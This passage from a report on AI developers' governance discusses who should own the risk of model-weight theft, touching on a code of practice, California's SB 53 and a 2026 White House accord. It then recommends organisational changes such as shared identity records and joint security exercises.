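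The code also includes an example of how to divide duties for managing the most serious risks from advanced models. A board committee oversees the work, and executives who run research or products own the risks. At least one other executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors them, and an auditor or similar official provides assurance to the board. A developer that follows this example is presumed to meet that part of the code, but it can choose another arrangement.

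OpenAI put Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, in charge of securing its internal systems. Under the code's model, an executive in his position could own the risk, but someone who doesn't run research or products would have to monitor how well it was managed. The Reuters story doesn't identify such a person, though OpenAI may have one. The model would allow that person to supervise both security teams or neither.

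California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers choose their own governance structure but requires them to follow it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices and its "cybersecurity practices" for protecting unreleased weights from internal and external parties. This passage doesn't mention guards or badges, but an employee who carries a drive out of the building is clearly an internal party.

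A developer must comply with its own framework. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* sets the penalty for failing to do so at up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote in its framework that its CISO and head of physical security both report to one CSO, that reporting line could become enforceable, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave it out. The developer could change the framework later if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

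Under SB 53's provision on theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them, an incident is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to tell the state about a spy who quietly copied a model, so regulators can't rely on these reports to learn whether a developer's security arrangements work.

The main US change in 2026 was a voluntary White House accord, signed on September 29 by the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. This is a reporting line of sorts, but the controls Mascellino describes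 concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. The description doesn't mention weight theft or building security.

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". A developer that takes the accord seriously could ask the same board committee to oversee the security of weights, so that both security teams brief the same committee without having to share a manager.

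### What a developer can do without reorganizing

Some of the most useful changes don't alter who reports to whom. In the 2019 ASIS survey, 70 percent of the organizations that had not merged any security functions had no plans to, so many companies may accept only changes of this kind.

- **Shared identity records.** The personnel database, badge system and computer accounts use the same number for each person, and a departure in one triggers action in the others. The shared record then needs strong protection, because an attacker who can change it may gain a door and an account at once.
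- **Joint exercises.** Both teams rehearse the six events, including at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and with one of the usual decision-makers missing. The developer times how long it takes to stop the action.
- **Written authority to act.** A short document names the duty officer and deputies, lists what they may do alone and gives the team heads a deadline for reviewing it afterward.
- **A named contact at each outside site.** The contract tells the operator's guards whose refusal they must accept.

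The chief executive should sign the written authority. If only the two team heads sign it, either could withdraw from it during an argument, when the company needs it most. The document should also protect a duty officer who suspends the wrong person in good faith. Without that protection, a junior officer will probably wait until morning before suspending a famous researcher's account.

Other changes require reorganization, such as combining the two budgets under one executive, moving insider-risk investigators out of one team, or taking security work away from someone who runs products. A developer can name an owner for the weights without reorganizing, but an owner without staff or a budget would have to ask both teams for help and would get the blame if the teams refused.

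A developer could start with the smaller changes and use the exercises to decide whether it needs the larger ones. If the teams are slow because nobody has the right telephone number, a new CSO would be an unnecessarily expensive fix. If they keep failing because one leader won't pay for a control that mainly helps the other, the chief executive has to change either the budget or the structure.
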